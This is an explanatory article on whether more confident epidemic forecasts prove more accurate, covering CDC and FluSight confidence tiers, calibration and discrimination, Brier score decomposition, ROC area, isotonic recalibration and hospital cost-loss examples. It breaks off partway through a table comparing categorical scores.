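# Do More Confident Epidemic Forecasts Prove More Accurate? Calibration, Discrimination and Scoring

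## What stated confidence means in an epidemic forecast

Epidemic forecasting predicts the course of an infectious disease in a population, such as how many people it will put in hospital next week or in which week a season will peak. Health agencies want these predictions because they have to plan vaccines, beds and staff for the coming weeks using surveillance data that arrive late and describe the past. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge, now called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers the latest completed season, for which academic, industry and government teams submitted weekly forecasts.

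Forecasters often say how confident they are in a forecast. Readers put more trust in a forecast made "with high confidence" than in one made "with low confidence", and more in a narrow range than in a wide one. Past forecasts can show whether the extra trust is deserved, but only if it is clear what the forecaster meant by confidence, and agencies mean different things by it.

### The parts of a forecast

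Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, define a forecast as a quantitative, probabilistic statement about something not yet observed, based on the data so far. To check a forecast later, readers need to know its target (the quantity being forecast), place, issue date and horizon (how far past the issue date it extends), as well as the outcome (the value that surveillance eventually yields).

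The target needs the most careful definition. In 2019, one FluSight target was the start of the influenza season, which CDC defined using the share of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness. CDC set a threshold at the average share during the non-influenza weeks of the previous three seasons, plus two standard deviations. The season began in the first week when the share reached that threshold and then stayed above it for at least two more weeks. With a vaguer target, such as "an early season", people could disagree afterwards about whether the forecast had come true.

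Forecast horizons can be misleading because of reporting delays. In the 2019 scheme, data for week 50 came out in week 51, and teams used them to make forecasts in week 52. The "1 week ahead" forecast was therefore for week 51, which was already over, and the "2 weeks ahead" forecast was for the current week. Only the 3-week and 4-week forecasts were for future weeks, one and two weeks away.

The outcome a forecast is judged against depends on which surveillance system measures it. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2024), issued before the winter, puts the previous winter's peak in weekly COVID-19 hospitalizations at 7.8 per 100,000 people in one system and 10.8 in another, which CDC used to calibrate its model. In one of CDC's scenarios, the coming winter's peak lay between 7.2 and 9.7. Any peak in that range would be "lower than last season" by the 10.8 figure, but could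 be higher or lower by the 7.8 figure.

### Probabilities, intervals and tiers

Lutz and colleagues point out that the size of a forecast's error, such as a peak predicted one week early, does not show how confident the forecaster was of being correct. Forecasters state that confidence in three forms.

Forecasters can state their confidence as a probability. A FluSight team forecasting the peak week divides a total probability of 1 among the possible weeks. It might put 0.1 on week 1, 0.7 on week 2, 0.2 on week 3 and 0 on every other week. For a yes-or-no event, forecasters can give a single probability. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many people, gave a 37% chance that US measles cases for that year would exceed 2,000, according to Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025).

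Forecasters also express confidence through the width of an interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. In the same Metaculus update, forecasters put measles cases in 2026 at 721, with a 50% interval from 306 to 1,572. They put the winter's combined peak of hospitalizations from influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) at 17.4 per 100,000, with an interval from 14.7 to 20.9. If both are 50% intervals, as the notation suggests, the forecasters were much surer about hospitalizations than about measles, because the top of the hospitalization range is about 1.4 times the bottom, compared with about five times for measles.

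Interval widths are comparable only at the same level, since a 90% interval is wider than a 50% interval drawn from the same beliefs. Intervals can also be conditional on a scenario. CDC's *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026) gives 90% intervals for two scenarios, one in which no variant emerges that can evade much of people's existing immunity and one in which a variant with a moderate ability to do so becomes dominant. If such a variant becomes dominant, an outcome outside the interval for the first scenario does not count against that interval.

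The remaining form is a confidence tier, one of a few ordered labels such as low, moderate and high. CDC's summer outlook also has a tier. CDC declared "moderate confidence" in the assessment as a whole, citing the information available, the gaps in it and the assumptions behind it. Short public summaries sometimes include no statement of confidence. In the summary on its *Respiratory Illnesses Data Channel*, for example, CDC projects about the same number of peak hospitalizations for 2026–27 as for the season before, without giving a probability, range or tier.

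### How agencies assign a tier

A tier usually starts as a judgment about evidence. CDC's *How CFA Conducts Risk Assessments* describes the procedure at the agency's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA), which adapted its methods from those of the World Health Organization and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. A team of risk assessors and disease specialists defines the pathogen, place, period and populations, and reviews the literature. For each population, the team then rates the likelihood of infection and the impact of the disease, both on a six-step scale from extremely low to very high, and uses a grid to combine the two ratings into an overall level of risk.

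Confidence is a separate rating. The team chooses low, moderate or high according to the quality and amount of the evidence and how well its different lines support one another. In a worked example on Marburg virus disease, a severe haemorrhagic fever, CDC's *What is a Qualitative Risk Assessment?* rates the likelihood as extremely low and the impact as high, so the overall risk is low, and the confidence is moderate. "Moderate" describes the evidence for the rating, not the chance of an outbreak. Neither document attaches a frequency to any of the tiers, so high confidence does not mean, for example, that a judgment should prove right nine times in ten.

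The UK's Human Animal Infections and Risk Surveillance (HAIRS) group, which assesses infections that might pass from animals to people, also asks what further research would do. Its rules, in *Appendix B. Assessing the quality of evidence and confidence in the risk* (2023), sort evidence into three grades:

- Good: further research is unlikely to change confidence in the information. Systematic reviews and established surveillance systems belong here.
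- Satisfactory: further research is likely to affect that confidence and may change the assessment. Observational studies and the opinion of a single expert are examples.
- Unsatisfactory: further research is very likely to affect confidence and likely to change the assessment. Individual case reports fall into this grade.

The confidence in the risk assessment is the grade given to most of the evidence. Agreement among experts and experience with similar incidents also count towards a rating of "good", while conflicting views and a lack of precedent count towards "unsatisfactory".

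Other fields have similar systems. GRADE, which rates medical evidence, has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. In a presentation published by the US National Academies, Schünemann described this certainty as confidence in the estimate of an effect. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which analyses computer threats, treats confidence as separate from probability. In its *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, high confidence generally means good information from several sources, most of them trustworthy, with little conflict among them. CIS adds that a high-confidence judgment might still be wrong.

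### "Roughly 80% chance, with low confidence"

A single sentence can give both a confidence tier and a probability, because the two mean different things. For its 2024–25 outlook, CDC defined three scenarios for the combined peak of COVID-19, influenza and RSV hospitalizations: similar to the previous season's peak (within 20%), lower by at least 20%, or higher by at least 20%. Nineteen experts filled in a questionnaire, discussed the results and their main disagreements at a workshop, and could then revise their answers. The final estimates were a 54% chance of a similar peak, 28% of a lower one and 18% of a higher one. The first two figures add up to 82%, and CDC reported a roughly 80% chance of a similar or lower peak, "with low confidence".

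The 80% in CDC's sentence is a probability about the winter, so "low" confidence must describe something else, presumably how well supported the 80% is. Some rating scales define their labels by frequency. On one of these, "low confidence" begins at a 2 in 10 chance of being correct and "medium" at 5 in 10, so CDC's sentence would contradict itself on that scale.

An urn is known to hold 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, so the chance of drawing red is 80%. A second urn holds an unknown mixture, with every proportion of red equally likely at the outset, and three draws (replacing the ball each time) have all been red. By Laplace's rule of succession, the standard formula for this case, the chance that the next ball is red is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), which is also 80%. After one more draw from each urn, again with replacement, the chance of red stays at 80% for the known urn whatever color was drawn.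 For the unknown urn, it rises to 5/6, or 83%, after a red ball and drops to 4/6, or 67%, after a blue one.

"80%, with high confidence" would suit the known urn and "80%, with low confidence" the unknown one. But someone who bet on red at many urns of both kinds, whenever the probability stood at 80%, would win about four times in five with either kind. The stated confidence indicates how easily the probability will shift, and in this example it is unrelated to how often the bet wins.

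The confidence tier is also easy to omit when reporting the estimate. CDC's caption to the chart of these scenarios gives the 80% without the "low confidence" label, as does the American Hospital Association's news item for hospitals, *CDC expects similar or lower number of hospitalizations in respiratory disease season* (2024).

### Likely to be right, or unlikely to move

A confidence tier can therefore be read in two ways. "High confidence" may mean that the statement is likely to be right (the accuracy reading) or that the estimate is unlikely to change when more evidence comes in (the stability reading). The wording of the HAIRS grades is close to the stability reading. CDC's criteria fit either one, since plentiful and consistent evidence could be expected to make a judgment both more accurate and less likely to change.

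Confidence labels can have two meanings within a single document. In the 2024–25 outlook, CDC also projected "with moderate confidence" that the peak for each of the three diseases would be similar to or lower than the year before. Those projections give no probability, so a reader will almost certainly take "moderate confidence" as a rough statement of how likely they are to be right. When the same kind of label appears next to "80% chance", it makes more sense as a comment on the evidence.

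If higher stated confidence means greater accuracy, statements in the higher confidence tiers should come true more often. Researchers can test this by sorting many statements by tier and counting how many in each tier come true. The test requires statements that an outcome could contradict, and a risk assessment may not contain any. For example, if CDC rates the Marburg risk as low and a handful of cases then occur, it is hard to say whether the rating was wrong.

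To test the stability reading, one records an estimate when it is issued and measures how far later versions move from it as new evidence accumulates. Estimates in the higher confidence tiers should move less. The test doesn't depend on whether the estimate was correct, but it does require that relevant evidence arrived in between and that the agency looked at it, because an estimate that nobody has revisited will also stay the same.

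CDC made a low-confidence assessment in August 2024 and reported it unchanged in the October and December updates of its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook*. The season did end with a similar peak, according to CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. On the stability reading, a low-confidence estimate should be liable to change, but this one did not. A single case is very weak evidence, though, and the assessment was only a broad category. The experts' 82% could have fallen to 65% and "similar or lower" would still have been the likelier result. A proper test of stability needs the probabilities behind the wording at each update.

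A forecast can also be stable over time but very uncertain. In October 2025, Metaculus described its measles forecasts as stable since July, yet the 50% interval for 2026 ran from 306 to 1,572 cases. The forecasters thus gave even odds that the count would fall outside that range.

### Which forms allow which check

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the forecasts prove right, so checking calibration requires confidence stated as a number, such as a probability or the level of an interval. Lutz and colleagues explain that FluSight groups forecasts by probability, for example all those between 10% and 20%, and looks at how often that group was correct. If 50% intervals are calibrated, about half of all outcomes should fall inside them.

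A confidence tier such as "low" or "high" does not, by itself, state a probability. If an agency's low-confidence statements came true 85% of the time and its high-confidence statements 95% of the time, nobody could call the labels miscalibrated, because "low" never meant any particular percentage. The same would hold if the shares were 30% and 40%. Readers can still check whether high-confidence statements came true more often than moderate ones, and moderate ones more often than low. To let readers check calibration as well, the agency has to publish the frequency each tier stands for.

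When a forecast combines these forms, each part must be checked separately. In its 2024–25 outlook, CDC wrote that experts estimated, "with moderate confidence", that the influenza vaccine's effectiveness against hospitalization would "likely" be between 33% and 50%. According to a footnote, CDC asked each expert for a 50% interval, then took the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. The range therefore combines intervals that should each contain the eventual value half the time, a lower probability than most readers would infer from "likely". Given enough such ranges, one could check whether about half contained the eventual value. The "moderate" rating can be checked only by comparing estimates in that tier with estimates in other tiers.

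Even that comparison is misleading if some statements cover more outcomes than others. "Similar or lower" covers two of CDC's three scenarios, while "similar" covers one. The broader statement comes true whenever the narrower one does, and sometimes when it does not. A tier of broad statements can therefore look more accurate than a tier of narrow ones, even if the forecasters could not tell which of their judgments were more likely to be right.

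## Calibration and discrimination are different properties

Readers expect about nine in ten "90%" forecasts to prove right. They also use stated confidence to choose which forecasts to rely on, expecting "90%" forecasts to prove right more often than "50%" ones. A forecaster can meet either expectation without meeting the other.

Calibration means that forecast probabilities can be taken at face value. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines it for any event that either happens or does not. For every probability p that the forecaster uses, the event should happen in a share p of the cases given that probability. To test stated confidence, the event is defined as "the forecast proved right".

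Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates forecasts that prove right from those that prove wrong. It is perfect when every right forecast has higher stated confidence than every wrong one, and absent when both groups have the same mix of confidence levels.

### Four forecasters

Suppose four forecasters issue 120 forecasts each. A, B and C each sort theirs into three tiers of 40, to which they assign a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of being right. D assigns 70% to every forecast. The example ignores sampling error, which would make the share of correct forecasts in each tier imprecise in a real record of this size.

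| Forecaster | Right at 50% | Right at 70% | Right at 90% | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 84 of 120 |
| B | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 84 of 120 |
| C | 8 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 48 of 120 |
| D | none issued | 84 of 120 | none issued | 84 of 120 |

A has both calibration and discrimination, and B has neither. B's stated probabilities average 70%, and 70% of its forecasts proved right, so comparing only these averages would miss the miscalibration. Calibration requires the two to agree at each stated probability, but B was underconfident at 50% and overconfident at 90%.

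C is overconfident by 30 percentage points in every tier, but C's 90% forecasts proved right three times as often as C's 50% forecasts, so a reader could have learned something from their order alone. Real forecasters have had similar records. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the stated chance was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. Rain became more frequent with each step up the scale, but followed only 50% of the forecasts of 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

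D is calibrated, but D's confidence gives no reason to rely on any one of the 120 forecasts more than another. The same is true of anyone who always forecasts an event's long-run frequency. *Calibration in Context* (2026) describes such a forecast as calibrated but without any discrimination. In *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, a review of methods for epidemics, Held and Meyer (2018) say the usual goal is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. By that standard A is better than D, since A's probabilities range more widely and are just as well calibrated.

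### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Each forecast scores (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average of these scores, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. A forecast stated at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while one stated at 50% scores 0.25 either way.

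A's 50% tier therefore averages 0.25. In the 70% tier, 28 correct forecasts score 0.09 each and 12 wrong ones score 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21. In the 90% tier, 36 correct forecasts score 0.01 each and four wrong ones score 0.81 each, for an average of 0.09. The mean of the three tiers is 0.183. The same arithmetic gives 0.210 for D, 0.237 for B and 0.303 for C. C would have scored better by stating 50% every time, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

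Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", so its values run from 0 to 2 and are twice those of the modern version for yes-or-no events. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version each paper used.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by misstating their confidence. If the true chance of being right is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

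q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. A score with this property is called proper. Held and Meyer warn against using the plain distance between p and y, which is not proper. If a forecaster has a true 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected distance of 0.42, while exaggerating to 100% gives only 0.30. Squaring the distance reverses the order, giving an expected score of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

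The same identity leads to a well-known split of the score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Let q now be the share of forecasts in a tier that proved right, and r the share that proved right overall. Applying the identity in each tier and averaging over all forecasts gives the mean of (p − q)² plus the mean of q(1 − q). Because the mean of q² exceeds r² by exactly the mean of (q − r)², the second part equals r(1 − r) minus the mean of (q − r)². So

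Brier score = mean of (p − q)² − mean of (q − r)² + r(1 − r).

Murphy called the first term reliability. It measures the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual shares, so a large value is bad. The subtracted term, resolution, measures how much the tiers differ in how often they proved right. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall share.

For C, the gap between p and q is 0.3 in every tier, so reliability is 0.3², or 0.09. The actual shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 differ from the overall share of 0.4 by 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so resolution is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

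| Forecaster | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.027 | 0.210 | 0.183 |
| B | 0.027 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.237 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.027 | 0.240 | 0.303 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

A and C have the same resolution. C scores worse mainly because it is miscalibrated, and slightly because uncertainty is higher when 40% of forecasts are right than when 70% are.

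In weather forecasting, the event is usually something like rain, and uncertainty is the same for every forecaster who covers the same days. But when the event is "the forecast proved right", uncertainty depends on the forecaster's own success rate. A forecaster who was wrong every time and always stated a 0% chance of being right would get a perfect Brier score of 0. Used this way, the score measures how well forecasters know their own accuracy, so one has to report that accuracy alongside it.

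Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to obtain the three terms. The method replaces each stated probability with the share of forecasts in its tier that proved right, then scores the forecasts again. C's score falls from 0.303 to 0.213. The difference of 0.090 is the reliability term, the part of the score that relabeling the tiers would remove. The method also scores a forecaster who always states the overall share, which for C's record gives 0.240. The difference between 0.240 and 0.213 is the resolution term.

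Siegert also notes that the overall share is often too easy a standard. If an outcome follows a season or a trend, a forecaster can show resolution just by knowing that pattern. In Siegert's example of European summer temperatures, which uses a related score for numerical forecasts, the resolution term was 0.079 compared with the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 compared with a simple forecast based on the previous year. Influenza is seasonal too, so the overall share may also be too easy a standard for influenza forecasts.

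### The area under the ROC curve

Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence tiers, regardless of whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. A forecaster with A's record reversed would be right 36 times in 40 at 50%, 28 times at 70% and 20 times at 90%. This forecaster's resolution would be 0.027, the same as A's, even though the most confident forecasts would be the least accurate. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who states 0% whenever the event happens and 100% whenever it does not, and who still has the highest possible resolution.

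The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve takes account of direction. Suppose a reader relies only on A's forecasts stated at 90%. These include 36 of the 84 right forecasts (43%, the hit rate) and four of the 36 wrong ones (11%, the false alarm rate). Lowering the threshold to include the 70% tier raises the hit rate to 76% and the false alarm rate to 44%. Relying on every forecast brings both to 100%. The ROC curve joins these points, starting from zero for both rates, and the area under it summarizes the result.

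The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen right forecast was made with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A has 84 × 36 = 3,024 pairs of one right and one wrong forecast. The right forecast had more confidence in 1,712 of them and the same confidence in 880, so the area is (1,712 + 440)/3,024, or 0.71. For C it is (1,856 + 512)/3,456, or 0.69. B's confidence was spread in the same way over right and wrong forecasts, and all of D's pairs are ties, so both have an area of 0.50. The forecaster with A's record reversed has an area of 0.29.

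C's area is almost as high as A's, because only the order of the tiers matters. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, changing the probabilities doesn't change the curve as long as they stay in strict order. If C had stated 97%, 98% and 99% for the same three tiers, the area would still be 0.69. Readers therefore can't tell from the area that events C gives a 90% chance happen only 60% of the time. For this reason, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, treats the ROC curve as a measure of potential usefulness and recommends checking calibration as well.

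### Right forecasts and rising cases

Epidemic forecasters often predict whether cases will rise or fall in each of many places. Some published evaluations calculate the ROC area with "cases rose" as the event. The area then measures whether the forecaster gave higher probabilities of a rise to places where cases rose than to places where they fell. This is useful, but it does not show whether the forecaster knows which predictions are likely to fail.

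Suppose a forecaster covers 100 regions and gives 50 of them a 90% chance of a rise in cases and the other 50 a 10% chance. The forecaster is in effect predicting a rise in the first 50 and a fall in the rest, each with 90% confidence. In each group, 45 predictions prove right and five prove wrong. The ROC area is 0.90 if the event is "cases rose", but it is 0.50 if the event is "the forecast proved right", because the right and wrong predictions all carried the same confidence.

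Both results are correct. The forecaster is very good at telling rises from falls, and a health department could use the forecasts to decide where to send staff. But the department could not use the stated confidence to identify the ten regions where the forecast was likely to be wrong. Testing whether more confident forecasts are more accurate requires the ROC area for telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The two areas are guaranteed to be equal only if every forecast predicts the same thing, such as a rise.

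### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of forecasts at that probability that proved right on the vertical axis, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. A's three points and D's single point all lie on it. B's points lie on a horizontal line at 70%, which means that B's forecasts have no resolution. C's points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal and 30 percentage points below it.

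The diagram is easy to draw with three tiers. But many forecasters state any probability between 0 and 1, and may never use the same one twice. The usual solution is to group forecasts into ranges of probability, called bins, as FluSight does.

The choice of bins can determine what the diagram looks like. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew the diagram for one method of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger, using forecasts for 86 days in the summer of 2016. The diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins looked very different, so an analyst could pick whichever number made the method look best. With 10 bins, the curve had a sharp spike near 25%, where a bin held few forecasts.

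Their remedy, which they call CORP, lets the data set the bins. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, and finds the best-fitting curve of that kind, a technique called isotonic regression. The procedure is simple:

1. Put the forecasts in order of stated probability, and give each a value of 1 if it proved right and 0 if it proved wrong.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two forecasts and give both their average.
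3. Repeat, merging whole groups where necessary, until the values never decrease.

Suppose five forecasts are stated at 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the first and third prove wrong. With wrong forecasts coded as 0 and correct ones as 1, the starting values are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The 30% forecast has a higher value than the 50% forecast, so the two merge and each gets 0.5. The values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which never decrease, so no further merging is needed. Each run of equal values forms a bin, so nobody has to choose the bin limits.

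Five forecasts are too few to show whether events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add consistency bands. They simulate outcomes as if the stated probabilities were right, redraw the calibration curve many times, and shade the range in which 90% of the simulated curves fall. A curve outside the band suggests more miscalibration than chance would produce. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable. Epidemic forecasts for neighboring states or successive weeks tend to fail together, so their bands will usually be too narrow.

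Isotonic regression assumes that the curve never falls. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that the method gives inferior results if the true relationship goes down anywhere. For the forecaster with A's record reversed, the procedure would merge all three tiers into one at 70%. The diagram would then show no discrimination, even though the high-confidence forecasts were the least accurate. Checking the raw share in each tier as well would reveal the reversal.

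CORP also gives its own version of Murphy's three terms, which add up exactly even when every stated probability is different. In Niamey, the forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the overall frequency of rain. Their discrimination term was 0.044, against 0.032 and 0.030 for two competing methods with better Brier scores, but their miscalibration term of 0.066 more than offset this advantage. As with C, relabeling could have fixed the problem. With the miscalibration removed, their score on the same days would have been 0.200.

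### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration means correcting a forecaster's stated probabilities using the forecaster's record. For C, "50%", "70%" and "90%" become 20%, 40% and 60%. C is then calibrated on that record, and the Brier score falls from 0.303 to 0.213. The order of the tiers does not change, so the ROC area is still 0.69.

The only way to calibrate B is to read every label as 70%, which turns B into D, with a Brier score of 0.210 and an ROC area of 0.50. A relabeling has to treat all 40 forecasts in a tier alike, and in each of B's tiers 12 of the 40 proved wrong. Separating those 12 from the rest would take information that B's labels do not contain. An order-preserving relabeling can at best keep the useful distinctions a forecaster has already made. For the forecaster with A's record reversed, merging the tiers removes the misleading order and raises the area from 0.29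 to 0.50, but no higher.

*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression reduces the calibration error to zero on the data used to fit it. A forecaster recalibrated this way will always look well calibrated on the old record, so the correction needs to be tested on later forecasts.

Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022) ran that kind of test on influenza in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*. They used 27 forecasters from the FluSight Network, a group of teams that had produced forecasts for nine past seasons (2010–11 to 2018–19). The forecasts covered the United States as a whole and its ten health regions. They had seven targets: the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the week the season began, the peak week and the height of the peak.

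Each of these forecasts spreads probability over many possible values, so Rumack and colleagues recorded how much of that probability lay below the value that eventually occurred. If a forecaster is calibrated, these figures are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. If they cluster near 0 and 1, outcomes fall in the tails too often and the forecaster is overconfident. If they cluster around 0.5, the forecaster is underconfident. The correction moves probability toward the parts of the distribution where outcomes have fallen more often than forecast. The final version was a weighted mixture of a flexible correction, a smoother one with only two parameters, and no correction.

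They corrected each season's forecasts using only forecasts from the other eight seasons. They limited these to forecasts made within three weeks of the same calendar week, because a forecaster's errors change as an epidemic develops. Some forecasters predict too little change from week to week, so their forecasts are too low while cases are rising and too high once cases are falling. A single correction for the whole season would mix the two errors.

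For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, recalibration brought all but two of the 27 forecasters close to perfect calibration. The two exceptions were forecasters that performed worse than a forecast giving every value the same probability. Recalibration also improved accuracy as measured by the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability given to the value that occurred. The average improvement across forecasters was about the same as from forecasting one week less far ahead. For the FluSight ensemble, which combines all 27, it was equivalent to about two days less. Combining the forecasts and then recalibrating worked better than recalibrating first.

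The results were weaker for forecasts of the season's start and peak, where only about three-quarters of the forecasters improved. Late in a season, the peak has usually passed and forecasters are rightly almost certain about it. The method classifies those forecasts as underconfident because the outcome repeatedly falls in the middle of a very narrow distribution. Applying the same correction to forecasts made before the peak was clear makes them too confident.

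Rumack and colleagues found that the two-parameter correction improved the average score after training on only two seasons, or roughly 150 past forecasts for each correction. The flexible correction needed four seasons. They caution that their forecasters used the same method in every season, and that a correction can make forecasts worse if a forecaster's errors change over time. A new disease has no earlier seasons on which to train a correction.

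They also say that recalibration can improve resolution if it takes the season into account, but otherwise leaves it unchanged. This is consistent with the limit on relabeling because the date adds information. Suppose B issued half of its 40 "90%" forecasts before the peak and half after it, and ten of the early ones and 18 of the late ones proved right. Someone who knew the date could relabel the early ones as 50% and leave the late ones at 90%. The forecasts would then discriminate because of the date rather than B's stated confidence.

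### What each failing costs a hospital

Whether miscalibration or a lack of discrimination does more harm depends on the decision. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains a simple model that meteorologists have used since the early twentieth century. In this model, a precaution has a fixed cost and prevents a loss that the event would otherwise cause. If the event has probability q, the average loss without the precaution is q times the full loss, so taking the precaution is cheaper whenever q exceeds the cost divided by the full loss.

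Suppose a hospital can open extra beds for a week for $55,000, and a surge of patients without those beds would cost it $100,000. It should open the beds when the chance of a surge is above 55%. Suppose also that each of the 120 forecasts predicts a surge the following week, so a forecast is right exactly when a surge comes. A hospital that takes the stated confidence at face value opens the beds at 70% or 90% and keeps them closed at 50%.

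| Forecaster | Weeks with extra beds | Surges without them | Total cost | Cheapest fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | $6.4 million | $6.6 million |
| B | 80 | 28 | $7.2 million | $6.6 million |
| C | 80 | 8 | $5.2 million | $4.8 million |
| C, relabeled | 40 | 24 | $4.6 million | $4.8 million |
| D | 120 | 0 | $6.6 million | $6.6 million |

The last column shows what the hospital would pay if it ignored the forecasts and did the same thing every week. The cheapest fixed policy is always to open the beds when there are 84 surges in 120 weeks, and never to open them when there are 48, as in C. C's totals are lower than the others only because there were fewer surges, so each total should be compared with the fixed-policy cost in the same row.

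The hospital pays $400,000 more by following C than it would by ignoring the forecasts. The extra expense comes from the 70% tier, where it spends $2.2 million on beds to prevent $1.6 million in losses from 16 surges. Relabeling corrects the miscalibration and makes C's forecasts useful. The hospital then opens beds only when C forecasts "90%", which now means 60%, and pays $200,000 less than under the fixed policy.

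With D's forecasts, the hospital opens beds every week and pays exactly what it would have paid with no forecast. A's forecasts save it $200,000 by identifying 40 weeks in which it is cheaper to keep the beds closed. Relabeling D's forecasts can't recover that $200,000, because they lack discrimination. With B's forecasts, the hospital loses $600,000 more than with D's because it trusts the "50%" label and leaves the beds closed in weeks when the chance of a surge is 70%. Relabeling B's forecasts would save that $600,000, but the hospital would then do only as well as it does with D's.

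*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic recalibration never increases the total loss on the record used to fit it, whatever the ratio of cost to loss. This guarantee does not extend to later seasons.

If opening beds cost only $12,500, the threshold would be 12.5%. Every stated probability is above that, and so is the true share in every tier, including C's lowest tier, at 20%. The hospital would open the beds every week with any of the four forecasters, so neither failing would cost it anything. Real cost-loss ratios may often be this low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners.

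Which of two imperfect forecasters is better can also depend on the user's ratio. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts in a 2023 paper. The Korean Space Weather Agency's probabilities were better calibrated than Trinity College Dublin's (miscalibration term 0.007 against 0.034) but discriminated less well (discrimination term 0.035 against 0.052). Users with a ratio of up to about 0.30 would have lost less by following the Dublin forecasts, while users with a ratio above 0.50 would have lost less by following the Korean ones.

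The Brier score gives equal weight to every ratio between 0 and 1, which may not suit a particular user. Richardson describes ECMWF forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened 2% of the time. On a scale where 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect, the forecasts scored only 0.06 by the Brier score but 0.65 by the ROC area. Users with low ratios benefited a good deal from them, while other users gained almost nothing. A hospital that knows its own costs can instead calculate how much past forecasts would have saved it, as in the table above.

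## Scoring forecasts that choose among categories

Many epidemic forecasts divide probability among several categories. In CDC's 2024–25 outlook, for example, the experts put 28% on a lower winter peak, 54% on a similar one and 18% on a higher one. To score such a forecast, an analyst has to decide how much credit to give the 54% and whether the split of the other 46% matters.

### Three scores

Suppose a forecast gives a probability p to each of r categories. Let y be 1 for the category that occurs and 0 for all the others. Three scores are in common use:

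Brier score = sum of (p − y)² over all r categories

Log score = −ln(p), where p is the probability of the category that occurs

Ranked probability score (RPS) = sum of (P − Y)² over the first r − 1 categories

P and Y are the running totals of p and y, starting from the lowest category. Lower is better for all three scores. The Brier score above is Brier's original version. With two categories, the RPS equals the modern Brier score for yes-or-no events.

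According to CDC, the combined peak in 2024–25 was 19.3 hospitalizations per 100,000 people, compared with 21 the winter before. This 8% fall was within the 20% limit for "similar". The experts' Brier score is 0.28² + (0.54 − 1)² + 0.18², or 0.322. Their log score is −ln(0.54), or 0.616.

For the RPS, the forecast's running totals are 0.28 and 0.82, and the outcome's are 0 and 1, which gives 0.28² + 0.18², or 0.111. Each term scores a yes-or-no forecast. The first scores the experts' 28% chance of a lower peak, which did not happen, and the second scores their 82% chance of a similar or lower peak, which did. The 82% is CDC's "roughly 80% chance".

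The table compares the experts with someone who gives each category a third, for the actual outcome and the two others.

| Outcome | Brier: experts | Brier: thirds | Log: experts | Log: thirds | RPS: experts | RPS: thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.842 | 0.667 | 1.273 | 1.099 | 0.551 | 0.556 |
| Similar (actual) | 0.322 | 0.667 | 0.616 | 1.099 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
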